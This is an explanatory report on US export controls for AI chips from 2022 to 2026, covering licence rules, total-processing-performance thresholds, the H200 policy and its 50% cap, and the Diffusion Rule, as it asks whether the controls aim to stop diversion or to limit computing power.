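# The purpose of AI chip export controls: stopping diversion or limiting sales

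## What the controls are and the two purposes attributed to them

Export controls on AI chips are United States rules that require a company to get a government licence before it sends the most powerful AI processors to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. These processors carry out the vast numbers of multiplications needed to train and run a large AI model, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. The first rules, in October 2022, applied to China. In November 2023 the United States extended the controls to dozens of other countries and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. In November 2026 it extended them to data centres that rent out computing power to such companies.

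People disagree about what the controls are for. Some say they exist to stop diversion, so chips may be sold widely provided that they stay with the buyers and uses that the government approved. Others say they exist to limit how much computing power some buyers, above all Chinese ones, can acquire at all. Better tracking of chips is a reason to sell more of them under the first view but not the second, because even a perfectly tracked chip adds to the buyer's computing power.

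### Who needs a licence, and for what

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), decides on licences and enforces both. The EAR govern goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Whoever sends a chip must apply for any licence required, including after the first sale. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, as when a distributor in Singapore ships servers on to Shenzhen. An in-country transfer is a handover to a new party within one country, as when the same distributor sells the servers to a firm across town. Diversion is the movement of a lawfully sold chip to a place, user or use that the seller's authorisation did not cover, usually through an unlicensed re-export or transfer.

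Most advanced AI chips are made outside the United States. Nvidia designs them in California and TSMC, a contract manufacturer, makes them in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule still brings them under American jurisdiction. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made chip is subject to the EAR when its origin, type and destination all fall within the rule. To meet the origin condition, the chip must be the direct product of listed technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR, or come from a plant where even one "major component" is the direct product of listed American technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A leading-edge chip can hardly avoid meeting this condition. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls from CSIS,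 a Washington think tank, two of the three leading suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys and Cadence, are American, and so are Lam Research and Applied Materials, which make chip-manufacturing tools.

The destination condition used to limit this rule to certain groups of countries and to Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere. It now covers the whole world, and BIS kept that scope in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the latest rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But not every chip subject to the EAR needs a licence. Whether it does depends on the chip's performance, the country, the buyer and the use.

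The most important country list for the controls is Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. It has more than twenty members, including Iran, North Korea and China, and for this purpose China includes Hong Kong. The chip rules name Macau alongside the group. Since 17 November 2023, whether a licence is needed has depended on the location of the buyer's head office as well as the delivery address. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, restates that an exporter needs a licence to supply any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company itself operates elsewhere, as a Beijing firm's Malaysian subsidiary does.

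Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a special reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, BIS and other agencies judge each application on its facts. BIS also adopted a presumption of approval in October 2023 for most buyers outside the D:5 countries and Macau. The review policy affects how many companies apply. When BIS moved some exports to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review, it expected about 100 more applications a year. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that companies are likelier to apply when refusal is not the default. A count of refusals therefore understates how many exports a presumption of denial prevents.

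Some sales do not require a licence application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) separates licence exceptions that require notice to BIS from those that do not. A validated end user, a buyer whom BIS has approved in advance on security and reporting conditions, can also receive controlled items without a licence for each shipment.

Remote access, which means using a chip's computing power over a network without possessing the chip, did not fit this scheme well. BIS concluded in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. On that view, until November 2026 a Chinese company could rent time in a third country on chips that no one could have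 sold to it without a licence. The new rule also makes assertions about the legal status of such earlier arrangements, which Morrison Foerster call contestable. Whatever their legal status, these arrangements diverted no chips, so anyone who sees a loophole in them is worried about who has the computing power and only indirectly about where the chips are.

### How the rules measure a chip

The rules sort chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), under the control-list entry 3A090:

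TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (D = A × B + C) that the chip can perform, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 follows the industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on the chip's data sheet. The bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of theirs; if it works at several bit lengths, the highest score counts. The definition uses the rate for dense matrices. Manufacturers also advertise a faster rate for sparse matrices, where zeros let the chip skip work.

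In an example from BIS, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Multiplying by bit length stops a designer from changing the score just by quoting a different precision.

Nvidia rates its H100 at about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The H200 has more and faster memory but the same arithmetic speed, and so the same TPP. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion operations per second, which gives 148 × 16 = 2,368, usually rounded to 2,400. By this measure, one H100 equals between six and seven H20s.

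In October 2023 BIS set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800 and a lower one at 2,400. The H20 is 32 points below the lower threshold. Chips below these thresholds can still be controlled because of their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. CSIS explains that this measure targets chips that have modest total performance because they are small, but are as efficient as the best.

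TPP can also be added up across chips, so it measures quantity as well as quality. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies to a data centre once it provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. About 760 H100s or 5,070 H20s would reach that threshold.

### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first required licences to send advanced AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China. In October 2023 it rewrote the performance thresholds and extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, by CSIS's count, effective 17 November. A rule of April 2024 adjusted the licence exceptions. In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor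 in an AI chip. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced worldwide licensing and national caps. It took effect on 13 January, with compliance due from 15 May (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025), but in May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. On 30 September 2025 BIS extended restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, then suspended that rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). On 15 January 2026 it began reviewing licence applications case by case for sales to China of the H200 and comparable or weaker chips. On 19 November 2026 it extended the controls to remote access, added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule.

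These rules have no single purpose that can be inferred from any one of them. In 2026, the same administration eased restrictions on sales to China in January and tightened restrictions on access from third countries in November. A claim about the purpose of "the controls" therefore has to specify the rule and the date.

### The two purposes, stated precisely

The purpose of a control is to stop diversion if the harm it guards against arises only when a chip goes to a place, user or use that BIS has not authorised. Sales to acceptable buyers who keep their chips are then harmless, however many chips are sold.

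The purpose of a control is to limit quantity if the harm grows with the computing power a buyer or country holds, even when no chips are diverted. Under such a control, monitoring may help count the chips, but good monitoring results are not a reason to approve more.

The quantity purpose comes in two forms, which people often conflate when arguing about the controls. A limit on sales to China also covers the rest of Group D:5 but is compatible with unlimited sales to everyone else. A limit on worldwide sales also restricts what buyers in friendly or neutral countries may acquire. The Diffusion Rule is the clear case of the worldwide form. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security undertook to "regulate the global diffusion" of the most advanced models and of large clusters of chips, and it capped the TPP that countries in its middle tier, such as India and Malaysia, could buy. A copy of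 the regulations that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026 still contained instructions for exporters applying for a country with a "per-country TPP allocation". Many people support a limit on China and oppose one on India, and the two positions are consistent.

The two purposes are also connected, because chips count as diverted only if they reach someone who is forbidden to have them. If the forbidden users are the Chinese armed forces and their suppliers, stopping diversion is a complete policy, and Chinese civilian companies can buy chips as long as none reach the military. If the forbidden user is China as a whole, stopping diversion enforces a limit on sales to China that is set at or near zero. Two officials could therefore both speak of "preventing diversion" while one would welcome large sales to a Chinese internet company and the other would refuse any sale.

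A ban on sales also needs monitoring, so the presence of monitoring does not prove that monitoring is the aim. If the United States banned all sales to China and did nothing else, a trader in a third country could buy chips legally and send them on, and the ban would cost Chinese buyers only a broker's margin. Any serious ban therefore needs customer checks, re-export licences and inspections in places where sales remain lawful. The October 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for the D:5 countries, but it also extended licensing to other countries and gave exporters five new "red flags", warning signs that a transaction may not be what it seems.

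A cap on sales does not prove that a rule is meant to limit quantity either, because a government that cannot inspect every data centre in a country may cap sales there to limit how many chips can be diverted. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, a primer on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that the Diffusion Rule's blanket national limits would hinder smuggling networks outside mainland China. Judging a rule's purpose therefore requires looking at how it combines checks and caps, in particular whether passing the checks lets a buyer exceed the cap.

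### What each purpose predicts

The table sets out what one would expect a rule to look like if it served one purpose alone.

| Feature of the rule | To stop diversion | To limit sales to China | To limit sales worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence trigger | Signs of risk, such as an opaque buyer or a country with a record of onward shipment | Chinese location or ownership, combined with the chip's performance | The chip's performance, at almost any destination |
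| Caps | None, or caps that rise as checks improve | A low or zero total for China, whatever the checks find | A total for each country or company |
| Exemptions | Buyers who accept inspection, wherever they come from | Buyers with no Chinese link, and chips too weak to matter | A few close allies, and small orders |
| Conditions | Customer checks and location reports that earn approval | Checks that keep chips out of China but earn a Chinese buyer nothing | Accounts of how much each buyer already holds |
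| Enforcement spending | Grows with the volume of approved sales, since every approved chip needs watching | Concentrates on smuggling routes into China | Goes largely into counting and licensing |

The conditions row is the strongest evidence of purpose, because it concerns what a buyer can achieve by cooperating. The spending row is the weakest. A small enforcement budget could mean that officials rely on refusing licences, which costs little, that they want sales to continue and would rather not look closely, or only that Congress gave the agency too little money. Spending becomes informative when compared with approvals. A government that approves many sales on condition of monitoring but pays for few inspectors is not acting as if diversion were its main concern.

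Other aims could also explain parts of the record. A government may want to secure domestic supply, and the January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay any American order. It may want revenue, and permit sales in return for a share of the proceeds. It may want market share for American hardware. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November rule, pairs the new restriction with a commitment to promoting "the global adoption of American technology". Or it may want bargaining power, because it can relax restrictions in exchange for something else, such as access to the critical minerals that Beijing has placed under its own controls.

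### The cost-free verification test

To tell these two purposes apart, suppose that BIS could verify every chip's location and user, at no cost, for as long as the chip works. If the rule would no longer lead BIS to refuse the sale, its purpose is to stop diversion. If it still would, the rule has some other purpose, probably to limit how many chips are sold.

In this test, "user" must include people who log in from another country, because otherwise a rented chip would count as verified even if a stranger were running it. The test must also assume that BIS could stop a violator from using the chips. If a Chinese ministry took over a civilian data centre, perfect tracking would reveal the seizure but not reverse it, and a refusal based on this fear would still be about diversion. Finally, an army might use a model that a permitted company trained on properly located chips. This is a real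 concern, and the October 2023 rule refers to AI models that could improve weapons. But no chip has been diverted in that case, so a refusal on this ground belongs with the limits on quantity.

Whether proving the chips' location would allow a sale depends on the rule. For the strongest chips, the presumption of denial that BIS applied to China in October 2023 did not lift for a buyer who could prove where the chips were, so the sale would still have failed. The stated reason for the November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries was a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there, as found by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Free verification would remove that risk.

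The January 2026 rule both guards against diversion and limits sales. If chips could not be diverted, its customer checks would be pointless, but its ceiling would still bind. The ceiling limits the total processing performance of a given product sent to China to half of what American customers have received. This shows that the ceiling is not about diversion, but it doesn't show which other purpose the ceiling serves. It could protect American customers in a shortage or keep China's computing power below that of the United States, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives both reasons for the rule's conditions. Telling the two apart would require seeing what BIS did with the ceiling once chips were plentiful.

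## What the rules say about sales to China

Three rules have set the terms for selling American AI chips to China. Under the rules of October 2022 and October 2023, exporters could expect a refusal for almost any data-centre chip above a fixed performance level. Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to consider chips with more than three times that performance, on nine conditions. The wording of the rules more often suggests an aim of limiting China's computing power than a concern about diversion, though none of the rules limits that power very tightly.

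### October 2022: from listed companies to a whole country

Before October 2022, BIS restricted China's high-end computing largely by targeting specific users and uses. Between 2015 and 2021, it put 28 Chinese organisations of particular concern on its Entity List, which means exporters need a licence to ship controlled goods to them. Four of them worked with supercomputers that the US government believed China was using in nuclear explosive activities. Such a list is a control on diversion, since it allows sales to anyone who isn't on it.

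In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the restrictions on those 28 organisations and added a different type of control, which applied to any buyer in China. Selling an AI chip there now required a licence if the chip had a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated much as TPP is today, and a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, not counting memory. Connection speed mattered because thousands of chips work together to train a large model and must keep exchanging intermediate results, so slow links leave fast processors idle. Nvidia's A100, its leading chip of 2020, narrowly met both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links carry 600 gigabytes per second.

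The license requirement covered exports, re-exports and transfers within China. BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, whether the buyer was a hospital or a missile laboratory.

Both sides of the argument about purpose can quote the reason BIS gave in its rule. BIS wanted to "limit the PRC's ability to obtain advanced computing chips", which suggests a restriction on quantity, but "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security", which suggests a restriction on users. The case for the second reading rests on military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing the barriers between its civilian and military industries. In the same rule's passage on chip-making, BIS said this policy makes it harder to tell which items will go to forbidden uses. If nobody can tell a civilian buyer from a military one, refusing everybody is a crude way to stop diversion, and it would be unnecessary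 if verification took no money or effort.

One detail of the October 2022 rule counts against that reading. The rule let BIS consider some applications case by case, weighing the applicant's "technology level, customers and compliance plans", but only for chip-making items, and only when the user in China had its headquarters in the United States or in certain friendly countries. An American company that wanted AI chips for its own data centre in Shanghai had no such route, however good its compliance plan. BIS evidently knew how to write a rule under which good monitoring could earn a licence, but it chose not to do so for AI chips, so the rule as written would have led it to refuse even a buyer whose chips it could fully monitor.

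### October 2023: from connection speed to density

Nvidia responded to the first rule by selling China the A800 and the H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second or less. The H800 kept the H100's TPP, more than three times the processing threshold, but needed no licence because the rule covered only chips that met both thresholds. CSIS describes a second weakness in the speed criterion, because manufacturers could understate the figure or sell chips with "configurable" speeds that the buyer could adjust after the sale. A buyer could also use more of the inferior chips, which was inefficient but worked.

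A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conceded that chips outside its definition "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped connection speed as a criterion and instead combined TPP with performance density, or TPP per square millimetre. (BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the connection speed criterion, but the revised definition omits it, and the law firm Baker McKenzie also describes it as removed.)

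| Data-centre chips covered | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 | Licence required, presumption of denial |
| TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS and may ship if BIS raises no objection within 25 days, but never to a military user |
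| Anything weaker | No licence under this control |

The density figure stops a designer from escaping the rule by cutting a powerful chip into pieces. Suppose a maker divides a chip with a TPP of 6,000 and an area of 600 square millimetres into three chips, each with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 200 square millimetres. Each piece is far below 4,800 TPP, but its density is still 10, so the presumption of denial applies. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 needs an area of at least about 811 square millimetres (4,800 ÷ 5.92) to keep its density below 5.92. That is close to the largest chip a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so the weaker chip uses as much expensive silicon as a much stronger one.

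The H800's slow links no longer exempted it under the new definition, because its TPP alone put it in the top category. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay below the remaining thresholds. The H20 uses the same piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, with much of its arithmetic capacity disabled. Its TPP is 2,368, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. It would have fallen into the second category if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 at that density, or a density of at least 3.2 at that TPP. It met neither condition, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence until the government intervened in April 2025. The government reversed that decision within months.

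BIS restricted sales of the H800 even though diversion was not the problem. The Chinese companies that bought the chips were the declared buyers and used them where they said they would. BIS's explanation of the density figure is the clearest statement of a concern with quantity in any of the three texts. BIS wanted to prevent buyers from acquiring "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would together equal the restricted ones. It was concerned about the combined performance of a buyer's chips, which checks on their location would not have changed.

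Two of BIS's replies to public comments fit the same reading. One commenter argued that exporters' sophisticated compliance programmes reduced the need for new controls, and BIS answered that companies' diligence does not replace regulation. When another asked for longer notice before rules took effect, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese users "stockpile" parts for future supercomputers, which is a problem only if the government cares how much those users have.

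But the October 2023 rule did not limit the total computing power China could buy. A Chinese company could lawfully buy any number of H20s. The rule limited the performance of each chip, which made a given amount of computing power more expensive because the buyer needed more chips, electricity and networking. BIS also left out chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as most gaming cards, as long as their TPP is below 4,800. If the government's only aim had been to limit China's total computing power, it would have counted the chips it allowed to be sold there.

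In the same document, BIS said its controls were "focused" and spared civilian trade, but admitted that military-civil fusion had made purely civilian sales much harder to identify. Its description is partly accurate for chips in the weaker category, because the exception excluded military users and allowed other sales unless BIS objected. If verification had taken no money or effort, that exclusion would have been easy to enforce, but nothing would have changed for chips in the top category.

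### January 2026: nine conditions for an H200

Since 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed applications to export certain chips from the United States to China and Macau case by case. To qualify, a chip must already be on sale in the United States, have a TPP below 21,000, and have a memory bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

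The ceilings are close to the specifications of existing products. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. Its closest rival, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the first ceiling, and a bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's B200, from the next generation, exceeds both ceilings, with a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000.

The applicant must also make several certifications. If an application neither includes them nor commits to supplying them before shipment, BIS reviews it under the presumption of denial instead. The table sorts the requirements by aim. Its last column applies the cost-free verification test, showing whether each requirement could still stop a sale to a civilian Chinese buyer that BIS could monitor perfectly.

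| Requirement | Main aim | Could it still stop the sale? |
|---|---|---|
| TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Quantity, through the power of each chip | Yes |
| Exporter reports its US shipments and the chip's specifications | Quantity, as the data for the cap | Yes, if the figures are missing |
| No delay to any US customer's order | Domestic supply | Yes |
| No loss of foundry capacity that would serve US users | Domestic supply | Yes |
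| Shipments to China and Macau no more than 50% of US shipments of the product | Quantity, possibly also domestic supply | Yes |
| No military, intelligence or weapons use, and no blacklisted party | Diversion | No |
| Know-your-customer checks, physical security and a list of remote users | Diversion | No |
| No unauthorised transfer of models trained on the chips | Control over what the chips produce | Yes |
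| Independent laboratory test in the United States | Quantity and revenue | Yes, if the chip is stronger than declared |

The conditions on users go further than those of any earlier rule on chips for China. The exporter must obtain a description of how the Chinese customer will screen its clients to keep military or blacklisted parties from using the chips over a network. The exporter must also name any intended remote users located in, or with a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. If the customer rents out computing power, it must also promise not to pass on the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of models trained on the chips to anyone the application does not name, unless BIS agrees. This promise addresses a harm that could arise even if no chips were diverted.

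These are mostly promises that the parties make before shipment. BIS commits to verifying the certifications by whatever methods it chooses, but the conditions include no duty to report the chips' location and no right to inspect the building. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that the bureau has "almost zero leverage" once the chips are in China. The threat of withholding future chips does little to deter a customer who can buy hundreds of thousands in one transaction. An agency that cared mainly about diversion would have focused more on what happens after delivery. The wording of the January 2026 rule also suggests that diversion was not the main concern, because it uses the verb "divert" only for foundry capacity that might go to China's chips instead of America's, and never for a chip that leaves its authorised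 user.

The laboratory test protects the performance ceilings and does not check who has the chips. A laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no stake in the sale, must test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter declared. This does not explain why the test must take place in the United States when the chips come from Taiwan. The Center for a New American Security's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) attributes this requirement to the Constitution's ban on taxing exports, since bringing the chips into the United States lets the government collect its 25% share as an import tariff. President Trump proclaimed that tariff the day after BIS released the rule.

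The two supply conditions could be the strictest. An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. BIS gave no method for judging either claim. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, proposes one that treats chips in stock separately from chips still to be made. Nvidia had about 950,000 unsold H200s in March 2026, and IFP found only weak public evidence that selling them to China would deprive American customers at current prices. It found strong evidence that making new H200s for China would. An H200 needs six stacks of a scarce type of memory and a B200 needs eight, so 100,000 new H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s. In TPP, America would lose 75,000 × 36,000 =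 2.7 billion and China would gain 100,000 × 15,800 = 1.58 billion, a loss 1.7 times the gain.

On that reasoning, an official who took the foundry condition literally would approve sales from stock and refuse nearly everything else while memory remained scarce. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, goes further and argues that faithful implementation would probably block most or all exports, while loose implementation would address none of the concerns behind the controls. The second point depends on how BIS behaves, but the first follows fairly directly from the text of the January rule, so the rule's strictest limit on sales to China may have nothing to do with China's conduct.

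### How the 50% cap works

The cap compares two running totals for each product. If U is the number of chips of one model that have gone to American customers for use in the United States, from the model's launch to the date of the application, then the most that China and Macau together may receive is

C = 0.5 × U

BIS set the limit in total TPP, but for a single chip model the ratio is the same whether one counts chips or computing power. If American customers have received one million H200s, China may receive at most 500,000. At about 15,800 TPP each, those chips total 7.9 billion TPP, about 660 times what a data centre may provide to Chinese-headquartered companies before the November 2026 rule on remote access applies to it. Matching that computing power would take more than three million H20s.

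Because U is a running total, the cap can rise but never fall. If American customers received another 200,000 H200s, China's allowance would grow by 100,000. The formula limits China's share to a third of all the chips of a given model that the two countries receive.

The cap for the H200 is probably somewhat under a million chips. CNAS estimated that two million were sold worldwide, assumed 85% went to American customers, and arrived at a cap of 850,000, or nearly 900,000 with AMD's chip included. IFP gives a range of 787,000 to one million. McGuire puts the cap at around a million and notes that the H100, which also falls under the performance ceilings, could add a similar number.

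Estimates of the cap's growth differ more. IAPS expected the cap to rise at first by 150,000 chips a quarter, which would require American customers to buy 300,000 a quarter. That is hard to believe, because IFP's figures show combined sales of H100s and H200s falling from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to newer models. CNAS's assumption that the cap has almost stopped growing looks safer.

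The cap does limit sales, but it is generous. CNAS estimates that it would allow China to import about twice the computing power that Chinese factories were likely to produce in 2026. The cap is also roughly as large as Nvidia's stock of H200s, so it does little to constrain the company, which could sell most of its inventory. It doesn't limit China's total computing power, because it doesn't count H20s, Chinese-made chips or smuggled ones. CNAS adds that the administration can change the rule or approve exports above the threshold at any time.

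Even so, the cap is hard to explain without some concern for relative power. The supply conditions already forbid any sale that delays an American order, so a cap meant only to protect American customers would be redundant. BIS may have wanted a backstop, since outsiders can count shipments more easily than they can check claims about foundry schedules. But BIS also wrote that the conditions should ensure that the destination's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". A fixed ratio suits that aim, at least for each model it covers.

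The same ratio would allow far more sales of newer chips, because the cap is tied to American purchases and is strict only for chips Americans have stopped buying. McGuire calculated that if BIS extended the formula to Nvidia's GB300, China could buy 2.5 million of them in 2027 and would install more than ten times as much computing power that year as it could with Chinese chips alone.

### The same chip by three routes

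The more lenient review policy of January 2026 applies only to chips shipped from the United States to a user in China or Macau. Suppose a Chinese internet company wants 10,000 H200s. If Nvidia applies to ship them from the United States to the company's data centre in Hangzhou, BIS reviews the application case by case. If a distributor in Singapore applies to send identical chips to the same data centre, the sale is a re-export and BIS presumes denial. BIS also presumes denial if the chips are for the company's subsidiary's data centre in Malaysia, even if they ship directly from the United States.

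Concern about diversion partly explains this pattern. Distributors in third countries are a known smuggling route, and chips sold through a single channel from the manufacturer pass through fewer hands. BIS also applies a presumption of denial to transfers within China, so an approved buyer can't readily resell its chips there.

The rule favours a Chinese company's data centre in China over its subsidiary's in Malaysia, which is hard to explain if the aim is to keep chips with approved users. American officials can visit a data centre in Malaysia more easily than one in Hangzhou, and the Malaysian government does not answer to Beijing, so the subsidiary should be the safer customer. The preference would be even harder to explain if verification took no effort, because BIS could then watch both sites equally well and the rule would still favour the one in China.

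Other aims better explain the preference for the direct route. The import tariff falls only on chips that enter the United States, so the preference protects the government's revenue. It also makes the 50% cap easier to administer, since every chip under the policy leaves from one country. McGuire notes that it also prevents Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres that compete with American cloud providers. He calls this a double-edged sword, because the chips BIS does approve will all be inside China, available for training AI models and for other sensitive work.

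In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on Chinese companies abroad to cover renting chips as well as owning them. BIS said the purpose was to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments, so that companies could not get round those controls through data centres in third countries. But the January policy had already relaxed the control on shipping the H200 to China itself, so for that chip the new restriction did more to steer Chinese demand away from foreign data centres than to keep Chinese companies from using it.

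## What the rules say about sales to other countries

The two purposes are easiest to tell apart in third countries. The United States does not treat a Brazilian bank or a Malaysian cloud company as a military rival, so a rule that restricts such a buyer must be meant either to keep its chips from ending up with somebody else or to limit how much computing power exists outside the United States and its closest allies. Since 2024 BIS has tried checks without caps, then checks with caps, and most recently checks again, with a limit on what data centres abroad may rent to Chinese companies.

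### Approved data centres: the programme of 2024

From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to dozens of countries besides China, including the Gulf states. BIS's default was to approve licences for most of these buyers, but exporters still had to apply for each sale. In October 2024, BIS let data-centre operators in those countries apply to qualify once, as validated end users, so that each sale to them would not need a separate licence.

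An operator applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which reviews its security, ownership and ties to countries of concern. Once approved, the operator keeps records of the chips it holds, reports on them to BIS and accepts government reviews. In exchange, suppliers can ship to it without a licence for each order. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) gives the aim as "quick and reliable export" to trusted buyers. For the January 2025 version of the programme, BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists security conditions that include checks on staff, suppliers and owners, and compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the standard that federal agencies apply to commercial cloud services.

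BIS was particularly strict about the movement of chips. An approved operator may move chips between its own approved sites, but it may not transfer them to another company in the same country, and it needs a separate authorisation to re-export them. An older validated end user programme for buyers in India and China allowed transfers within each country.

All this fits the aim of stopping diversion, because an operator qualifies for chips by showing that it can keep them from being diverted, and quotas for approved operators came only with the next rule. But BIS excluded the D:5 countries, so a data centre in Shanghai could not apply, even though the older programme had admitted Chinese buyers. The exclusion could mean that BIS doubted anyone could properly inspect an AI data centre in Shanghai, or that it did not want the chips there however good the inspection.

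### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

Three months later BIS required a licence to send the most powerful chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that sorted countries into what most commentators call tiers. The top tier held 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy without a licence or a national cap if they certified how they would use the chips. The rules for the bottom tier, made up of the D:5 countries and Macau, did not change. The remaining countries, about 120 of them, were in the middle tier.

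The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) limited its top tier to places whose governments had taken steps against diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the common security interests of the United States and its allies. The second criterion is unrelated to tracking chips.

A buyer in the middle tier had several ways to obtain them:

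| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s, roughly | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26,900,000 a year for each buyer | 1,700 | Buying directly from the exporter and certifying the year's total |
| Ordinary licence | 790,000,000 for each country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | An application with a firm purchase order |
| Ordinary licence, after assurances | Up to 1,580,000,000 for each country | 100,000 | A commitment by the buyer's government to protect the chips |
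| National validated end user | For each company in each country, 633,000,000 in early 2025, rising to 5,064,000,000 in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Approval by BIS on security conditions |

Under the ordinary route, BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country reached its allocation and refuse them after that. The allocation limited the installed stock, so a chip would stop counting if it failed or its owner lawfully resold it. BIS planned to track progress toward the allocation by adding up the TPP it had licensed, and to publish running totals.

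The small-order exception made this cap looser than it appears, because small orders needed no licence and so would not have counted towards it. Thirty separate buyers, each taking the full 1,700 H100s, could have brought 51,000 into a country in one year, slightly more than its three-year allocation. BIS explained that orders of this size supplied far too few chips to train the most advanced models. That is true of each buyer alone, and BIS was evidently more concerned about large clusters than about national totals.

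Each approved operator had its own allocation, and several could work in one country. In an example from BIS, a company without validated status uses up part of its host country's allocation every time BIS licenses a sale to it. Once BIS approves the company as a national validated end user, the company draws on its own larger allocation, and its new chips no longer count against the country's.

A different status, the universal validated end user, let companies from the United States and the 18 partners build data centres in most of the world with a single authorisation. A company could put no more than 25% of its total computing power outside the top-tier countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that tier. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

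### What the caps were for

BIS wrote that the national caps would limit the risk of diversion, citing credible reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries "in a range of uncontrolled destinations". Low national caps would also push operators to seek validated status, which would subject them to inspections and security rules that BIS could not otherwise impose.

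In *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*, a February 2025 commentary for the German think tank MERICS, Hmaidi and Chang add that a country with a limited supply of chips has a reason not to resell them to China. This is plausible for a government but less so for a trader, because the smuggler keeps the profit and leaves fewer chips for every other buyer who shares the quota. Scarcity would help by raising the price a smuggler could get at home, but a quota can deter smuggling reliably only if the government that holds it polices its own companies.

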